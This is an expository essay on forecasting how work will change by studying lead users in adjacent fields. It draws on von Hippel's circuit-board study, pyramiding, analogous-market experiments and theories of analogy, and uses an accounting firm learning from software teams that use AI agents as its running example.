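# Forecasting technological change from lead users in adjacent fields

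## What it means to forecast from lead users

Forecasting from lead users means predicting how an organisation, an occupation or an industry will work by studying people who already work that way, often in a different field. Suppose an accounting firm in late 2026 has to decide how many trainees it will want in 2029. Its partners could spend a few weeks with software teams that use AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. They would see engineers describe a job in a paragraph, hand it to an agent and spend the rest of the morning checking the results. The partners might then predict that by the end of 2029 agents will prepare most of the firm's bank reconciliations and accountants will mainly review them, so the firm will need fewer trainees and more reviewers.

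Accounting is the target field here, whose future the partners want to know. Software is an adjacent field because, although the work is different, the partners think the same problem arises there a few years sooner.

### Von Hippel's definition

The term "lead user" comes from market research. A manufacturer that wants to know what customers will need in five years usually asks customers, and most of them have never lived under the conditions that will create the need. Eric von Hippel (1986), in *Lead Users*, proposed asking a particular minority instead. A lead user meets two conditions:

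1. The user has a need that will become general in a marketplace, and has it months or years before most of that marketplace does.
2. The user stands to benefit significantly from a solution.

A factory is a lead user of a process improvement if it badly needs the improvement today and its competitors will need it in two years. It may be an ordinary user of everything else it buys.

A user who faces a need early has experience that nobody else has yet. A user who expects a large benefit from solving the problem also has a reason to work on it, so an investigator may find a half-built solution as well as a complaint. *Lead User Analyses for the Development of New Industrial Products* (Urban and von Hippel, 1986) bases this second point on earlier studies of industrial innovation, which found that firms invest more in a solution when they expect to gain more from it.

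People in the target field, however thoughtful, can have trouble imagining its future because they are used to current methods. *Predicting the Source of Innovation* (von Hippel, 1988) supports this with experiments on problem-solving. In a 1942 experiment, Abraham Luchins gave two groups puzzles about measuring out water with jars, after teaching one group a roundabout formula. When a simpler method would work, 81% of the people who knew the formula kept using it, while nobody in the other group used it. Karl Duncker found that people who had just seen an object in its usual role, such as a paper clip holding papers, were worse at thinking of an unusual use for it, such as bending it into a hook. His experiment had only 14 subjects, but two later, larger ones gave the same result. An accountant who has reconciled ledgers by hand for twenty years is in a similar position when a consultant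 asks how agents might change the job.

Von Hippel argues that lead users can serve as a "need-forecasting laboratory" because what is familiar to them "lie[s] in the future for most". He grants that familiar things limit their thinking as much as anyone's, so he does not credit them with special foresight. The forecaster's job is then mostly to observe them, and much less to collect opinions about the future.

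Using von Hippel's idea to forecast adds risk in two ways. He wanted to know what products to develop, so "months or years" was precise enough, and his definition includes no method for predicting when something will happen. The definition also concerns a single marketplace, whereas the accounting firm is looking at an occupation other than its own.

### Lead users and early adopters

Lead users differ from early adopters, a term that the sociologist Everett Rogers made popular. Rogers classified people by how soon they take up something new relative to everyone else, not by whether their needs will become common. (In his scheme, early adopters come second, after a small group of "innovators"; in looser use the term covers both.) An accountant who subscribes to every new AI product out of curiosity is an early adopter. A short-staffed tax practice that can't get through the filing season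 without automating half its work is a better candidate for a lead user, provided that other practices are heading for the same shortage.

Lead users and early adopters overlap. Urban and von Hippel treat early adoption as one of three rough signs that a user expects a large benefit, along with dissatisfaction with existing products and a history of building or modifying products. Their own survey suggests that early adoption is a very rough sign. They questioned firms that used software to design printed circuit boards, which hold the chips in electronic equipment, and used a statistical procedure to sort 136 replies into a lead group and the rest. The lead group had started earlier, in 1973 on average against 1980. But in the function that best separated the groups, building one's own system had a weight of 0.94 and the year of adoption only 0.16. Both variables had also been used to sort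 the replies, so the weights describe this sample and do not test the definition. Still, one firm in the survey had put more than 25 person-years into its own system, and a researcher who looked only for the first buyers of commercial products could easily have missed it.

The distinction matters because, as Urban and von Hippel note, citing Rogers's work, early adopters tend to differ in significant ways from later adopters. Someone who watches early adopters may learn mainly what enthusiasts enjoy.

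### Three claims in one forecast

"Accountants will work with agents in 2029 the way software engineers do now" sounds like one claim. It contains three:

1. Software engineers are ahead on a trend that accounting shares.
2. Accountants will adopt the same practice.
3. They will do so by 2029, that is, after a lag of about three years.

Each claim can be false even if those before it are true, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose the partners give an 80% chance that engineers are ahead on a shared trend, a 60% chance that accountants will follow if so, and a 50% chance that they will follow by 2029 if they follow at all. The probability of the whole forecast is then 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 24%. Although none of the three judgements looks pessimistic, the forecast is more likely to be wrong than right. I suspect most forecasters would admit that people tend to skip this multiplication when they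 hear a vivid account of life in the lead field.

The claim about position fails when the people studied are not ahead of anyone. Some of what software teams do with agents in 2026 may be experiments that their employers will drop. The claim also fails when they are ahead on a trend specific to their own field, and people still disagree about whether this is true of software engineers.

A practice can also be sound and advanced but of no use to the target. One lead user in the circuit-board survey had built a system for laying out boards curved into three-dimensional shapes, which helps when a board has to fit inside a telephone handset. When von Hippel and Glen Urban described it to other firms alongside three alternatives, 6.5% ranked it first. They had expected few firms to prefer it, and had included it to identify respondents who would favor anything exotic.

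On the lag, von Hippel cites Edwin Mansfield's study of 12 important innovations in coal, steel, brewing and railways. In three-quarters of the cases, more than 20 years passed before all the major firms had adopted the innovation. Von Hippel welcomes this slow diffusion because it means that some users are far ahead of the market at any moment. But it is a risk for a firm whose hiring plan ends in 2029, since a forecast that is right about the practice but wrong by ten years would leave the firm short of trainees for most of a decade.

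### Where the idea came from

The oldest relative of lead-user forecasting is precursor forecasting, which tracks machines rather than the people von Hippel studied. The forecaster takes two technologies, one of which has tended to trail the other, and uses the known curve of the earlier one as a guide to the shape of the later one (Fleisher and Bensoussan, *Technological Forecasting*, 2007). The standard example uses the speed of combat aircraft to forecast the speed of transport aircraft. Technology forecasting began after the war, when the US government wanted to identify technologies of military importance, and *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (National Academies, 2010) dates its spread among companies to the 1960s and 1970s. By July 1967 the field was large enough for the OECD to publish a survey of its techniques, Erich Jantsch's *Technological forecasting in perspective*.

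In the 1970s researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) made themselves lead users. Butler Lampson (1972), in *Why Alto*, asked the company to pay for 10 to 30 copies of a personal computer, the Alto, at about $10,500 each. At the time, most computer users shared one large machine with many others. Lampson presented the purchase as a test of the laboratory's theories about cheap, powerful personal computers. The Alto would show whether the theories were right, and if they were wrong, the researchers could "find out why".

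Lampson (1988), in *Personal Distributed Computing*, later set out the policy behind the Alto. The researchers tried to predict how hardware would develop, began work on a new kind of system five to ten years before anyone could sell it, and used their own systems every day. Their prediction held up well on price. Lampson estimates that an Alto would have cost $40,000 as a commercial product in 1974, and that in 1984 about $3,500 bought a computer with four times the memory and disk storage, though half the display. The way of working took longer to arrive than the hardware. Lampson says that in 1984 very little software for the cheap machine made real use of the networked style of work that PARC had developed. The Computer History Museum puts the Alto's lead at 15 years, which is more accurate for ways of working than for prices.

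PARC's researchers also failed to think of one major application, the spreadsheet. The probable reason, according to Lampson, is that a research laboratory had nothing to put in one apart from its annual budget and some purchase orders. The researchers each had a computer years before most people did, but that gave them no head start on the arithmetic that fills an ordinary office. A forecaster who took PARC as a preview of office work would have predicted the screen, the mouse and the network, but not the spreadsheet.

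Von Hippel's papers followed in the 1980s and gave the idea a definition and a procedure. Its best-known slogan is usually credited to the novelist William Gibson. The earliest printing in the correspondence that O'Toole (2010) collected in *Modern Proverb* is from the San Francisco Examiner of April 19, 1992, and reads "The future has arrived - it's just not evenly distributed yet." O'Toole found the same words in the Seattle Times two years later. The version with "already here" appears in 1995, once attributed to a Doug Kalish. The newspapers quote Gibson at second hand, and the researchers had not traced the line to his own writing. In any wording, the slogan is incomplete as a forecasting rule because it gives no way to tell which unusual practices will spread and which will stay unusual.

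Chris Dixon, a technology investor, was more specific. In *What the smartest people do on the weekend is what everyone else...* (2013), he predicted that the weekend hobbies of the smartest people would be everybody's weekday activity "in ten years". This is a complete forecast of the kind set out above because it includes whom to watch, the claim that everyone else will follow, and the lag. Dixon reasons that business people chase near-term returns, while hobbies reveal what clever people do when money is no constraint. His examples are the personal computer, the web, blogs and most open source software. All of them succeeded, and he does not count the hobbies that stayed hobbies. Fred Wilson, another investor, endorsed the argument in AVC's *Hobbyists* (2013) and repeated Dixon's list of current candidates, which began with "math-based currencies".

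Dixon and von Hippel would send a forecaster to different people. Von Hippel looks for users with a pressing problem and a lot to gain from solving it, because they will have worked hardest on it. Dixon looks for people with no financial reason for what they do. A hobbyist can be a lead user, but having a hobby doesn't make it likely that others will come to share the hobbyist's need.

### How it differs from extrapolation and base rates

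The accounting firm could also forecast by plotting the share of accounting work that agents did in each of the last few years and extending the line. In *Methods of Technological Forecasting*, François Hetman (1977) criticizes such projections because the forecaster assumes that the framework of the past "will continue practically unchanged" as far as the forecast reaches, which he thought especially hard to justify for social phenomena. With only two or three points on the plot, the firm also couldn't be confident of the line's direction.

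Or the firm could use a base rate, the frequency of an outcome in a defined set of past cases. The partners would list earlier office technologies that looked as promising at the same stage and count how many reached most accounting firms within three years. This count would give them a probability directly and help guard against excitement, but they couldn't learn from it what the new work would be like. From an afternoon with a software team, by contrast, they might learn that reviewing could become the scarce skill.

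A forecaster who relies on lead users does not escape assumptions of continuity either. Instead of assuming that the target's future will resemble its own past, the forecaster assumes that it will resemble another group's present. That is the better bet when the target has little relevant data of its own and conditions are changing quickly. Von Hippel drew the line in the same place: in high technology, ordinary users' experience is often out of date before a product reaches them, while in "the relatively slow-moving world of steels and autos" typical users could judge new models perfectly well. (That was in 1988, and few people would now put cars on the slow list.)

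The same firm can need its own records for some forecasts and lead users for others. An accounting firm has decades of data on staff turnover, fees and seasonal workload, and should use that data to forecast them. But it has perhaps two years of scattered trials of working alongside agents, so the partners can learn more about that from lead users elsewhere than from their own trials.

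## Finding users who are ahead of the target field

The easiest software team for the accounting partners to visit is one where somebody's nephew works, but the nephew's team may not be ahead of anyone. Urban and von Hippel devised a more systematic way to choose. They wrote it for manufacturers planning a product, and a forecaster can follow it with small changes:

1. Name the trend on which some users are ahead of others.
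2. Choose measures of a user's position on that trend.
3. Choose signs that a user would gain a lot from solving the problem that the trend creates.
4. Screen a population for people who score high on both counts.
5. Interview those people about what they already do.

A manufacturer would then show the resulting idea to ordinary users, to see whether they want it too.

### Naming the trend

If the forecaster picks the wrong trend, the screening will find people who are ahead on something that doesn't matter to the target field. Urban and von Hippel began by telephoning the managers of circuit-design groups and asking which engineer the others turned to with difficult problems. After talking with these engineers, they concluded that the trend to follow was density, meaning how closely chips and circuits are packed on a board. Density had been rising for years, and the reasons for it still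 applied. A denser board uses less material, fits into a smaller product and runs faster because signals have less distance to travel. A trend with a known and continuing cause is a better basis for a forecast than a past rise alone.

They admit that this choice was a matter of judgement and that other trends in the field might have been equally important. They suggest screening on several candidate trends at once when the choice is in doubt. If the same people are ahead on all of them, the choice hardly matters. Otherwise, the investigator should work separately with the group that is ahead on each trend.

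The engineers they consulted worked in the market whose needs they wanted to predict. This is easy to forget when the lead users are in another field. If the partners ask software engineers which trend is important, they will hear about one in software. They would do better to ask the accountants whom colleagues consult about automation, then look for fields where the trend those accountants name is further along. Suppose the accountants say that staff spend a growing share of their time checking work that software has prepared.

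### Measuring position and benefit

A measure of a user's position should be one that a respondent can report accurately over the telephone. There were three for density: the average number of layers in a firm's boards, the width of the printed lines, and whether the firm soldered components directly to the board's surface, since these can be smaller than components with legs. All three describe what the firm does, so the answers don't depend on how advanced respondents feel.

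A forecaster comparing two fields also needs a measure that means the same thing in both. The number of lines of code written by agents has no equivalent in accounting, but programmers and accountants could both report what percentage of their working hours they spend checking an agent's output, or the longest job they will give an agent without checking on its progress.

To gauge benefit, Urban and von Hippel turned their three rough signs into questions. They asked whether the firm had built its own design system, how satisfied it was, on a seven-point scale, with commercial ones, and when it had first used such software. They also asked respondents to place their firm on a four-step scale from late adopter to "always at the leading edge". Building a system is the hardest of these signs to fake because it costs a lot of money. Respondents can easily overrate their firms, and 62% placed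 theirs above the step labelled as the industry's mainstream.

Of the responding firms, 23% had built their own systems, although suppliers had predicted that few would because of the cost and expertise required. These firms wanted denser boards, faster turnaround and better links to manufacturing, among other things. Similarly, AI vendors asked for introductions to their most advanced users may not know about the organisations that found their products inadequate and built something else.

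### Screening for a lead group

In 1985 Urban and von Hippel drew names at random from a professional association's membership and from a large supplier's list of current and potential customers. About 178 people qualified. A cluster analysis, which groups similar replies, put 38 of the 136 replies in a lead group.

| | Lead group (38) | Others (98) |
|---|---|---|
| Built their own design system | 87% | 1% |
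| Used surface-mounted components | 87% | 56% |
| Average layers per board | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Average line width (thousandths of an inch) | 11 | 15 |
| Satisfaction with commercial systems (out of 7) | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| Self-rated innovativeness (out of 4) | 3.3 | 2.4 |

The groups differ in the expected direction on every row, but the gap on the first row is so wide that the lead group is almost the same as the set of respondents whose firms had built their own system.

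When the analysis allowed three groups instead of two, one group of 57 respondents was more puzzling. All of them used surface-mounted components, compared with 85% of the lead group, but they trailed the lead group on layers and line width. None had built a system, and on average they were fairly satisfied with what they could buy. A manufacturer looking for a new product would learn little from these people, but I think a forecaster should be slower to drop them. Most accounting firms will buy their tools, so a satisfied buyer who is ahead on part of the trend may resemble the future accountant more closely than a builder does.

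Splitting the respondents into two groups explained only 24% of the variation in their replies, and splitting them into three explained 37%. Respondents within a group still differed a great deal, which suggests that being a lead user is a matter of degree. Morrison, Roberts and Midgley (2004), in *The nature of lead users and measurement of leading edge status*, proposed replacing von Hippel's category with a continuous score.

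According to *Measuring Lead Userness* (2025), there is still no consensus on how to reliably measure whether a consumer is a lead user, and definitions in the literature are inconsistent. A forecaster can partly guard against this by screening the same people twice, using different but equally reasonable questions. If the second set of questions picks out mostly different people, the label "lead user" depends more on the questionnaire than on the respondents.

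### Interviewing the lead group

For the interviews, Urban and von Hippel recruited experts from five lead-user firms with facilities near MIT, including Bell Labs, Honeywell and Raytheon. All but one of the firms had developed a design system in-house. The experts met as a group to specify the best system that current technology allowed for laying out dense boards. They could include a feature only if at least one of their organisations had already implemented it.

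The restriction was meant to keep out "dream" features, and forecasters should copy it. If an engineer tells the accounting partners that agents will soon run whole projects unattended, that is a forecast, and von Hippel's argument gives no reason to trust it more than anyone else's. But the partners learn about present practice if the engineer says that the team left an agent alone for six hours last Tuesday and describes what it got wrong.

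The five firms' experts came up with a system that combined existing features for the first time. It would store all its data centrally, send designs to computer-controlled machine tools, simulate a board's electrical, thermal and mechanical behavior, and handle up to 20 layers.

### Testing the concept on other users

Urban and von Hippel then described the concept on a single page and asked users to compare it with the best commercial system, the system for curved boards, and whatever they were already using. The descriptions were labeled only with letters, so respondents couldn't tell which one came from lead users. Of the respondents, 78.6% ranked the concept first, 9.8% preferred their current system, and 4.9% preferred the best commercial one. Their average stated probability of buying the new system was 51.7% at $150,000 and 37.7% at $200,000. They still preferred the new system to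 the best commercial one when the new system cost twice as much.

Ordinary users' answers matter most for forecasting, and 80.5% of them ranked the concept first, against 92.3% of lead users. Both groups were small, with 43 ordinary users and 17 lead users. Some lead users probably skipped the question, since 92.3% matches 12 out of 13 but no whole number out of 17. Both shares are higher than the overall 78.6%, so the overall figure must include respondents who belong to neither group. The concept's margin over its rivals was so large that none of this threatens the main finding, but the 12-point gap between the groups could easily be chance.

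The two groups also seemed to want the same things. Both rated the systems on 17 attributes and gave the most weight to power and value for money, followed by how well a system fitted with other equipment. The weights did not differ significantly between the groups. Respondents had doubts about the new concept, which scored below other systems on ease of maintenance and on how easily a factory could make the boards it designed.

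The study is often a newcomer's first evidence that lead users can predict a market, but it supports a narrower claim. Nobody built or sold the system, so the respondents were judging a page of text, which could not reveal technical failures or cost overruns. The researchers also did not ask a group of ordinary users to design a rival concept. They assumed from earlier research on problem-solving that such a concept would be worse. It may well have been, but any competent group free to combine the best features of five firms' private systems might have produced a concept that beat the products then on sale.

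The survey is also hard to use for predicting when a change will happen. Ordinary users liked the concept immediately, in the mid-1980s. Either they already had the need, in which case the lead users were not far ahead of them, or they could recognize a good solution to a need they did not yet have. The survey doesn't show which of these is true, or when the respondents' firms would buy, particularly since the researchers questioned users but not the other people who have a say in a large purchase.

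Lead users may love an idea that ordinary users don't. Urban and von Hippel discuss how to tell whether such an idea is early or will never spread, which is part of testing whether a practice will carry over.

### Pyramiding

Screening works when the investigator has a list of the population and the resources to question most of it. The accounting partners have no list of software teams that use agents, and few of the teams on such a list would be lead users.

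The alternative is pyramiding. The investigator asks someone with a strong interest in the subject to name a person who knows more, puts the same question to that person, and continues until the people named no longer know more than those who named them. Pyramiding is a variant of snowball sampling in which respondents suggest people with more expertise than themselves, rather than just other people of the same kind.

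*Pyramiding* (von Hippel, Franke and Prugl, 2009) reports four experiments comparing pyramiding with mass screening, which means interviewing every member of a group. On average, pyramiding reached the most expert person in a group after interviews with 28.4% of its members, and one of the top three after 15.9%.

Interviewing the members in any order and stopping early would achieve part of this saving. Someone who interviewed them at random would meet the top expert about halfway through on average, and one of the top three about a quarter of the way through. Pyramiding still does better. It also gives the investigator a reason to think the search is over, because the chain keeps returning to the same name, while a random interviewer can't be sure until they have interviewed everyone.

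Stockstrom, Goduscheit and colleagues (2016) repeated the comparison with 942 children in 42 school classes. Pyramiding was again significantly more efficient at finding rare individuals, and its advantage grew with the size of the population, which is encouraging for a search through a whole occupation. But the classes had about 22 children each, and classmates know one another far better than people in an industry do, so the percentages from either set of experiments are a poor guide to how many calls the partners would have to make.

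A chain of referrals may lead from one field into another because lead users are more likely than other people to connect groups that otherwise have little contact. *The Social Network Position of Lead Users* (Kratzer, Lettl and colleagues, 2016) compared 126 lead users with 141 other people, using data from lead-user projects at 11 companies, including Siemens and Deutsche Telekom. It found that the lead users more often lay on the shortest path of acquaintance between two others, as people who connect separate groups tend to do.

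But the companies had found those lead users by pyramiding, and a method that follows acquaintances tends to find well-connected people. The same researchers found a similar link among 267 adolescents in 11 high school groups, using the students' self-assessments, so the search method probably doesn't explain the whole link. If lead users do tend to be bridges, an investigator should ask each one for a name outside the field as well as one inside it.

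Unlike screening, referral leads to whoever is best known, which in a fashionable subject may mean whoever gives the most talks. The partners can correct for this by asking everyone they are referred to their screening questions. They could then rule out a well-known engineer whose team gives agents only ten-minute jobs, since that engineer is not ahead on the trend that interests them.

### How far afield to look

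Von Hippel (2005), in *Democratizing Innovation*, distinguishes lead users in the target market from those in "advanced analog" fields. Surgery and chip manufacturing, a typical pair of analogous fields, share almost no suppliers or products, but both have to keep impurities out of the air. He says lead users in analog fields are harder to find but have produced the most radical and profitable innovations. 3M looked outside its target markets in the lead-user projects discussed later with the results from product development.

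The best experiment on distance between fields is by Franke, Poetz and Schreier (2014), in *Integrating Problem Solvers from Analogous Markets in New Product Ideation*. They chose three groups who dislike their safety equipment and often leave it off: carpenters with breathing masks, roofers with safety belts, and inline skaters with kneepads. In telephone interviews, 71 people from each group had up to five minutes to suggest an improvement to each of the three products, in random order, which produced 639 ideas, a third of them for the person's own field. Experts in each field then rated the ideas for novelty and usefulness without knowing who had proposed them.

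Because everyone worked on all three problems, differences in talent between the groups could not explain an overall difference between insiders and outsiders. The researchers counted carpentry and roofing as near to each other, since both are skilled trades, and skating as far from both. After adjusting for personal characteristics, they estimated these average scores, in standard deviations from the mean:

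| Source of the idea | Novelty | Immediate usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Someone in the field itself | −0.13 | 0.14 |
| Someone in a near field | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| Someone in a far field | 0.10 | −0.11 |

Novelty rises with distance from the target field, and usefulness falls by about as much. Both changes are modest, at roughly a quarter of a standard deviation across the full range. For comparison, novelty was 0.30 higher for the person with the strongest lead-user characteristics than for an average person in the field. Asking outsiders, from near and far fields combined, gave 63% of that gain.

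The averages don't show that distance helps most among the more original ideas. The outsiders' advantage was almost zero (0.03) at the 25th percentile of originality and 0.41 at the 85th. So an investigator who searches distant fields should expect many ordinary suggestions and a better chance of a very original one.

Franke and colleagues are cautious about the finding on distance because they did not design the experiment to test it. Every "far" pairing involved skaters, who were on average more than ten years younger than the tradespeople, and the skaters' youth or creativity may explain some of the result.

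The design has a more basic limitation for forecasting. The researchers used each field as both the source of ideas and the target, deliberately cancelling out any lead one field had over another. They wanted to know whether an outsider's view helps even when the outsider's field is no more advanced, and they found that it does. The partners, however, are relying on software being ahead, which the experiment did not test. They also want to observe what engineers already do, whereas the experiment's participants invented ideas on the spot for equipment most of them had never worn.

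Novelty is also less useful to a forecaster than to a manufacturer. A manufacturer can make money from an idea because nobody else has had it, but originality doesn't make a practice more likely to spread. The usefulness rating is closer to what a forecaster needs because it included the number of people who would find the idea useful, and it fell with distance from the target field. I would therefore use far fields to extend the list of possible changes, and give more weight to near fields when judging which of those changes will happen.

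Franke and colleagues advise looking for fields that are more advanced than the target, as well as considering their distance from it. They suggest three signs of this advancement that an outsider can check: the problem is more extreme there, its consequences are more serious, or more people have been working on it for longer. For a maker of skating pads, they propose stunt shows, where the falls are worse; equipment for people with brittle bones, who suffer more from a fall; and car seat belts, which have a far larger market.

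The accounting partners could apply the same signs to their own problem, the growing burden of checking work that software has prepared. Software teams qualify because of how many people there are working on it. A bank's card-fraud department may qualify because its problem is more extreme, since computers there judge far more payments than staff could read and somebody has to decide which ones a person will check. The partners could also visit an aircraft maintenance organisation, where a missed error can kill people. If all three have started to train some staff mainly as checkers, the partners have a better reason to expect the same in accounting than if they had seen it only in software.

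## Testing whether their practice will carry over

Suppose the partners visit all three fields and find that each has started to train some staff mainly as checkers. Whether accounting firms will do the same depends on why the other fields did. If software teams need checkers because agents produce work faster than anyone can read it, accounting may soon have the same problem. But if the aircraft maintenance organisation trains them only because a regulator demands a second signature on every repair, the partners can learn little from it about accounting, which has different rules.

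Any forecast from lead users is an argument by analogy: two fields are alike in some known respects, so a further feature of one will probably appear in the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), nobody has formulated an acceptable general rule for such arguments. Counting likenesses doesn't work, because many of them are irrelevant. For example, the philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same color as", applied to swans, follows the same logical rules as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. Swans of the same color often gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect congruent line segments to do so.

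### Shared relations and surface likeness

In *Structure-Mapping* (1983), the psychologist Dedre Gentner distinguished the attributes of things from the relations between them. In her theory, an analogy carries over relations, not attributes. Accountants and programmers share an attribute if both spend the day at a screen, and a relation if, in both jobs, the speed of checking limits how much work a team can accept. Carroll and Sørensen (2024), in *Strategy Theory Using Analogy*, repeat her arithmetic example: although 3 is much more like 2 than like 200, "3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4" is no better an analogy than "3 is to 6 as 200 is to 400", because only the doubling matters.

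In Gentner's theory, relations also count for more when they belong to a connected system, a property she calls systematicity. In software, for example, agents might make drafts easier to produce, so engineers ask for more of them, checking becomes the bottleneck, and managers train checkers. If every link in this chain has a counterpart in accounting, the partners have a better case that the practice will carry over than any isolated resemblance would give them.

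A closer match between two systems does not always make an analogy stronger. The encyclopedia gives the example of microbes discovered in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggest that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars today is more like Antarctica than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago was, but the argument is weaker for present-day Mars because cold hinders life. A forecaster therefore has to know whether a shared feature helps or hinders the practice. If software teams adopted agents despite a shortage of experienced reviewers, the same shortage in accounting is no reason to be more confident that accountants will adopt them.

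Companies often choose analogies based on superficial similarities. *Strategy Making in Novel and Complex Worlds* (Gavetti, Levinthal and Rivkin, 2005) describes how Enron, after apparent success in trading gas and electricity, looked for other markets with fragmented demand, opaque prices and expensive distribution systems. Its executives decided that telecom capacity was one, but their comparison left out the standard contracts that had made efficient trading possible in gas and electricity. Telecom capacity did not suit such contracts, the telecom companies that dominated the market resented the newcomer, and the venture was a disaster.

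People may not notice what has drawn them to an analogy. Gavetti and colleagues describe an experiment in which Thomas Gilovich asked Stanford students of international conflict to advise on an invented crisis where an aggressive state threatened a small democracy. One version contained reminders of the Second World War, such as a president from New York and refugees in boxcars. Another suggested Vietnam, with a president from Texas and refugees in small boats. Students who read the Second World War version were more likely to favor meeting aggression with force. But when Gilovich asked how similar the crisis was to each war, the two groups gave the same answers. The partners may likewise overestimate how relevant a software team is because it happens to be building accounting software, and asking them how similar the fields are would not reveal the influence.

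### Looking for the causes

The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed stricter conditions in 1966. In the lead field, the shared features must be causally related to the feature the forecaster wants to predict. The two fields must also not be known to differ in the properties and causes essential to the argument. Physicists once modeled heat conduction as fluid flow. For Hesse, that analogy became unacceptable once they discovered that heat, unlike fluid, is not conserved.

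Paul Bartha's version, from 2010, is looser and easier to apply. It requires a clear connection in the lead field between the shared features and the predicted one, which can be causal or a strong correlation. It also requires some reason to think that the same connection could hold in the target field, and no critical difference between the fields that would prevent it. Which differences are critical depends on the conclusion, so the same two fields can support one forecast but not another.

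An analogy can support one forecast better than another, as Carroll and Sørensen show with Glassdoor, a website where employees review employers. Its founders pitched it to investors as "Tripadvisor for jobs". Tripadvisor gets credible reviews cheaply because many people travel and like to describe their trips. Many people also have jobs, so a forecast that Glassdoor would collect useful reviews looks reasonable. But Tripadvisor earns much of its money from hotels that bid for advertising, and job openings are less frequent and less standardized than hotel vacancies, so the analogy gives less support to a forecast about revenue. Similarly, software could be a good guide to which tasks accountants will delegate but a poor guide to what their firms will charge.

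To find the causes, Carroll and Sørensen advise starting from the outcome and asking why it happened in the lead field, before listing any likenesses. The partners might come back from the software team with five candidate explanations for its heavy use of agents, and a question about accounting for each:

| Possible cause in software | Question for the accounting firm |
|---|---|
| **Cost of error:** the team can reverse most faulty changes | Can staff correct a wrong entry before a lender or tax authority relies on it? |
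| **Ease of checking:** automatic tests catch many faults in minutes | Which results can staff compare with an independent record, such as a bank statement? |
| **Regulation and liability:** no licensed person has to sign for the code | Who signs the accounts, and would the insurer pay for an agent's mistake? |
| **Data and tools:** the agent can open all the code and its history | Can an agent reach the ledgers and invoices, and will clients allow it? |
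| **Who pays and who benefits:** the employer buys the agent and keeps the time it saves | If the firm bills by the hour, does it lose income when a job gets faster? |

The engineers may be wrong about these causes, so it is useful to compare software teams that differ on one of them. If teams that write code for medical devices use agents as much as teams that write shopping websites, liability probably doesn't slow adoption much. If they use agents far less, the partners should expect slower uptake wherever an accountant has to sign. The teams will differ in other ways too, but the comparison is still better evidence than an engineer's opinion.

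When a cause is missing from the target, the forecaster has to ask whether it could appear by the forecast date or whether something else could have the same effect. A firm can replace hourly billing with fixed fees in a year, but it cannot change the law on who may sign an audit. Carroll and Sørensen, writing for strategists, say it doesn't matter if some conditions are false today, since the strategist can work to make them true. A forecaster usually can't do this and must estimate the chance that somebody else will make them true.

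Carroll and Sørensen also suggest making the comparison with a case that failed, so the partners could look for an occupation that tried agents and gave them up. If accounting matches that occupation as well as it matches software, the partners have either left out an important cause or become too confident in the ones they listed.

### When only lead users like the practice

The partners can also describe the software team's way of working to accountants and ask whether they want it. The result would be hard to interpret if the accountants who are furthest ahead were enthusiastic and the rest were indifferent. Urban and von Hippel offer two possible explanations. Ordinary users may find the idea too novel to appreciate now, but come to prefer it as their needs catch up with those of lead users. Or the idea may continue to appeal only to lead users.

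They list two signs that lead users' preferences foreshadow everyone's:

- Ordinary users judge products by the same qualities as lead users and give them similar weights. They then only have to understand the new product to want it.
- Among ordinary users, approval rises steadily with expertise.

Three other signs suggest that the idea will stay with lead users, or with some of them:

- Lead users themselves split into camps, with some keen and others not.
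- Approval is closely tied to characteristics that only one segment of users has.
- The most expert of the ordinary users respond weakly or are divided.

Urban and von Hippel call these "possible indicators". They had no later sales data to test the indicators against, so a forecaster should use them to adjust a probability but not treat them as conclusive.

Their own finding that lead and ordinary users of circuit-board software gave similar weights is less certain than it seems, because a test with only 17 lead users could have missed a sizable difference. Lead users gave almost no weight to ease of maintenance and upgrading (−0.03), while ordinary users gave it 0.19. The gap may be due to chance, or firms that had built their own systems may have cared less about maintenance because they could do repairs themselves. A practice that depends on that skill could succeed among lead users and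 fail among buyers who rely on a supplier for support.

The sign about expertise has a different weakness. If the accountants who have used agents the most also like them the most, experience may have won them over, or they may have used agents more because they liked them from the start. The partners could separate these explanations by choosing a dozen accountants at random, having them work with agents for three months, and asking for their views before and after. Urban and von Hippel similarly suggest letting users try a prototype and then testing their reactions.

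### Adjusting for a different mix of tasks

Even if every cause carries over, the amount of use may not, because the two fields do different mixes of work. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) analyzes a similar problem in medicine. Researchers in Los Angeles run a randomized trial and measure a treatment's effect in each age group. New Yorkers are older on average, so the overall effect in Los Angeles will be wrong for New York. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, the researchers can calculate New York's overall effect by weighting the Los Angeles effect for each age group by that group's share of New York's population and adding up the results.

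A forecaster can do the same with types of task:

**Target's rate of use = the sum, over all task types, of (target's share of tasks × lead field's rate of use)**

Here is an invented example, in which the rate of use is the percentage of tasks that people give to an agent:

| Task type | Share of software tasks | Share of accounting tasks | Rate of use in software |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer can check the result | 60% | 20% | 90% |
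| A person can check it quickly | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| A person can check it only by redoing the work | 10% | 50% | 10% |

In software the overall rate is (0.6 × 0.9) + (0.3 × 0.4) + (0.1 × 0.1), or 67%. With accounting's shares it is (0.2 × 0.9) + (0.3 × 0.4) + (0.5 × 0.1), or 35%. A forecaster who copied the software figure would predict almost twice as much use. The 35% is the rate accountants would reach if they treated each type of task as engineers do now, but the calculation does not show when they would reach it.

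The calculation assumes that the rate for each task type is the same in both fields. Suppose that fear of liability makes accountants delegate only 50% of the tasks that a computer can check, instead of 90%. The total falls from 35% to 27%. Now suppose that the 90% rate is right, but accountants delegate 30% of the tasks that a person can check only by redoing them, instead of 10%. The total rises from 35% to 45%. This 20-point error changes the total more than the 40-point error because half of accounting's tasks are of this type. But engineers' work provides the least evidence about such tasks, since they make up only a tenth of it. The partners should therefore spend much of their visit on these tasks, even though the engineers rarely do them.

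The assumption can also fail if the forecaster has sorted the tasks by the wrong feature. In another of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, the researchers know people's language skills but not their ages. Language skill doesn't affect how the treatment works and is only a proxy for age. If New Yorkers acquire the skill younger, a New Yorker and an Angeleno with equal skill will differ in age and may respond differently. The correct adjustment depends on why skills differ between the cities, which the researchers can't learn from the data on skills.

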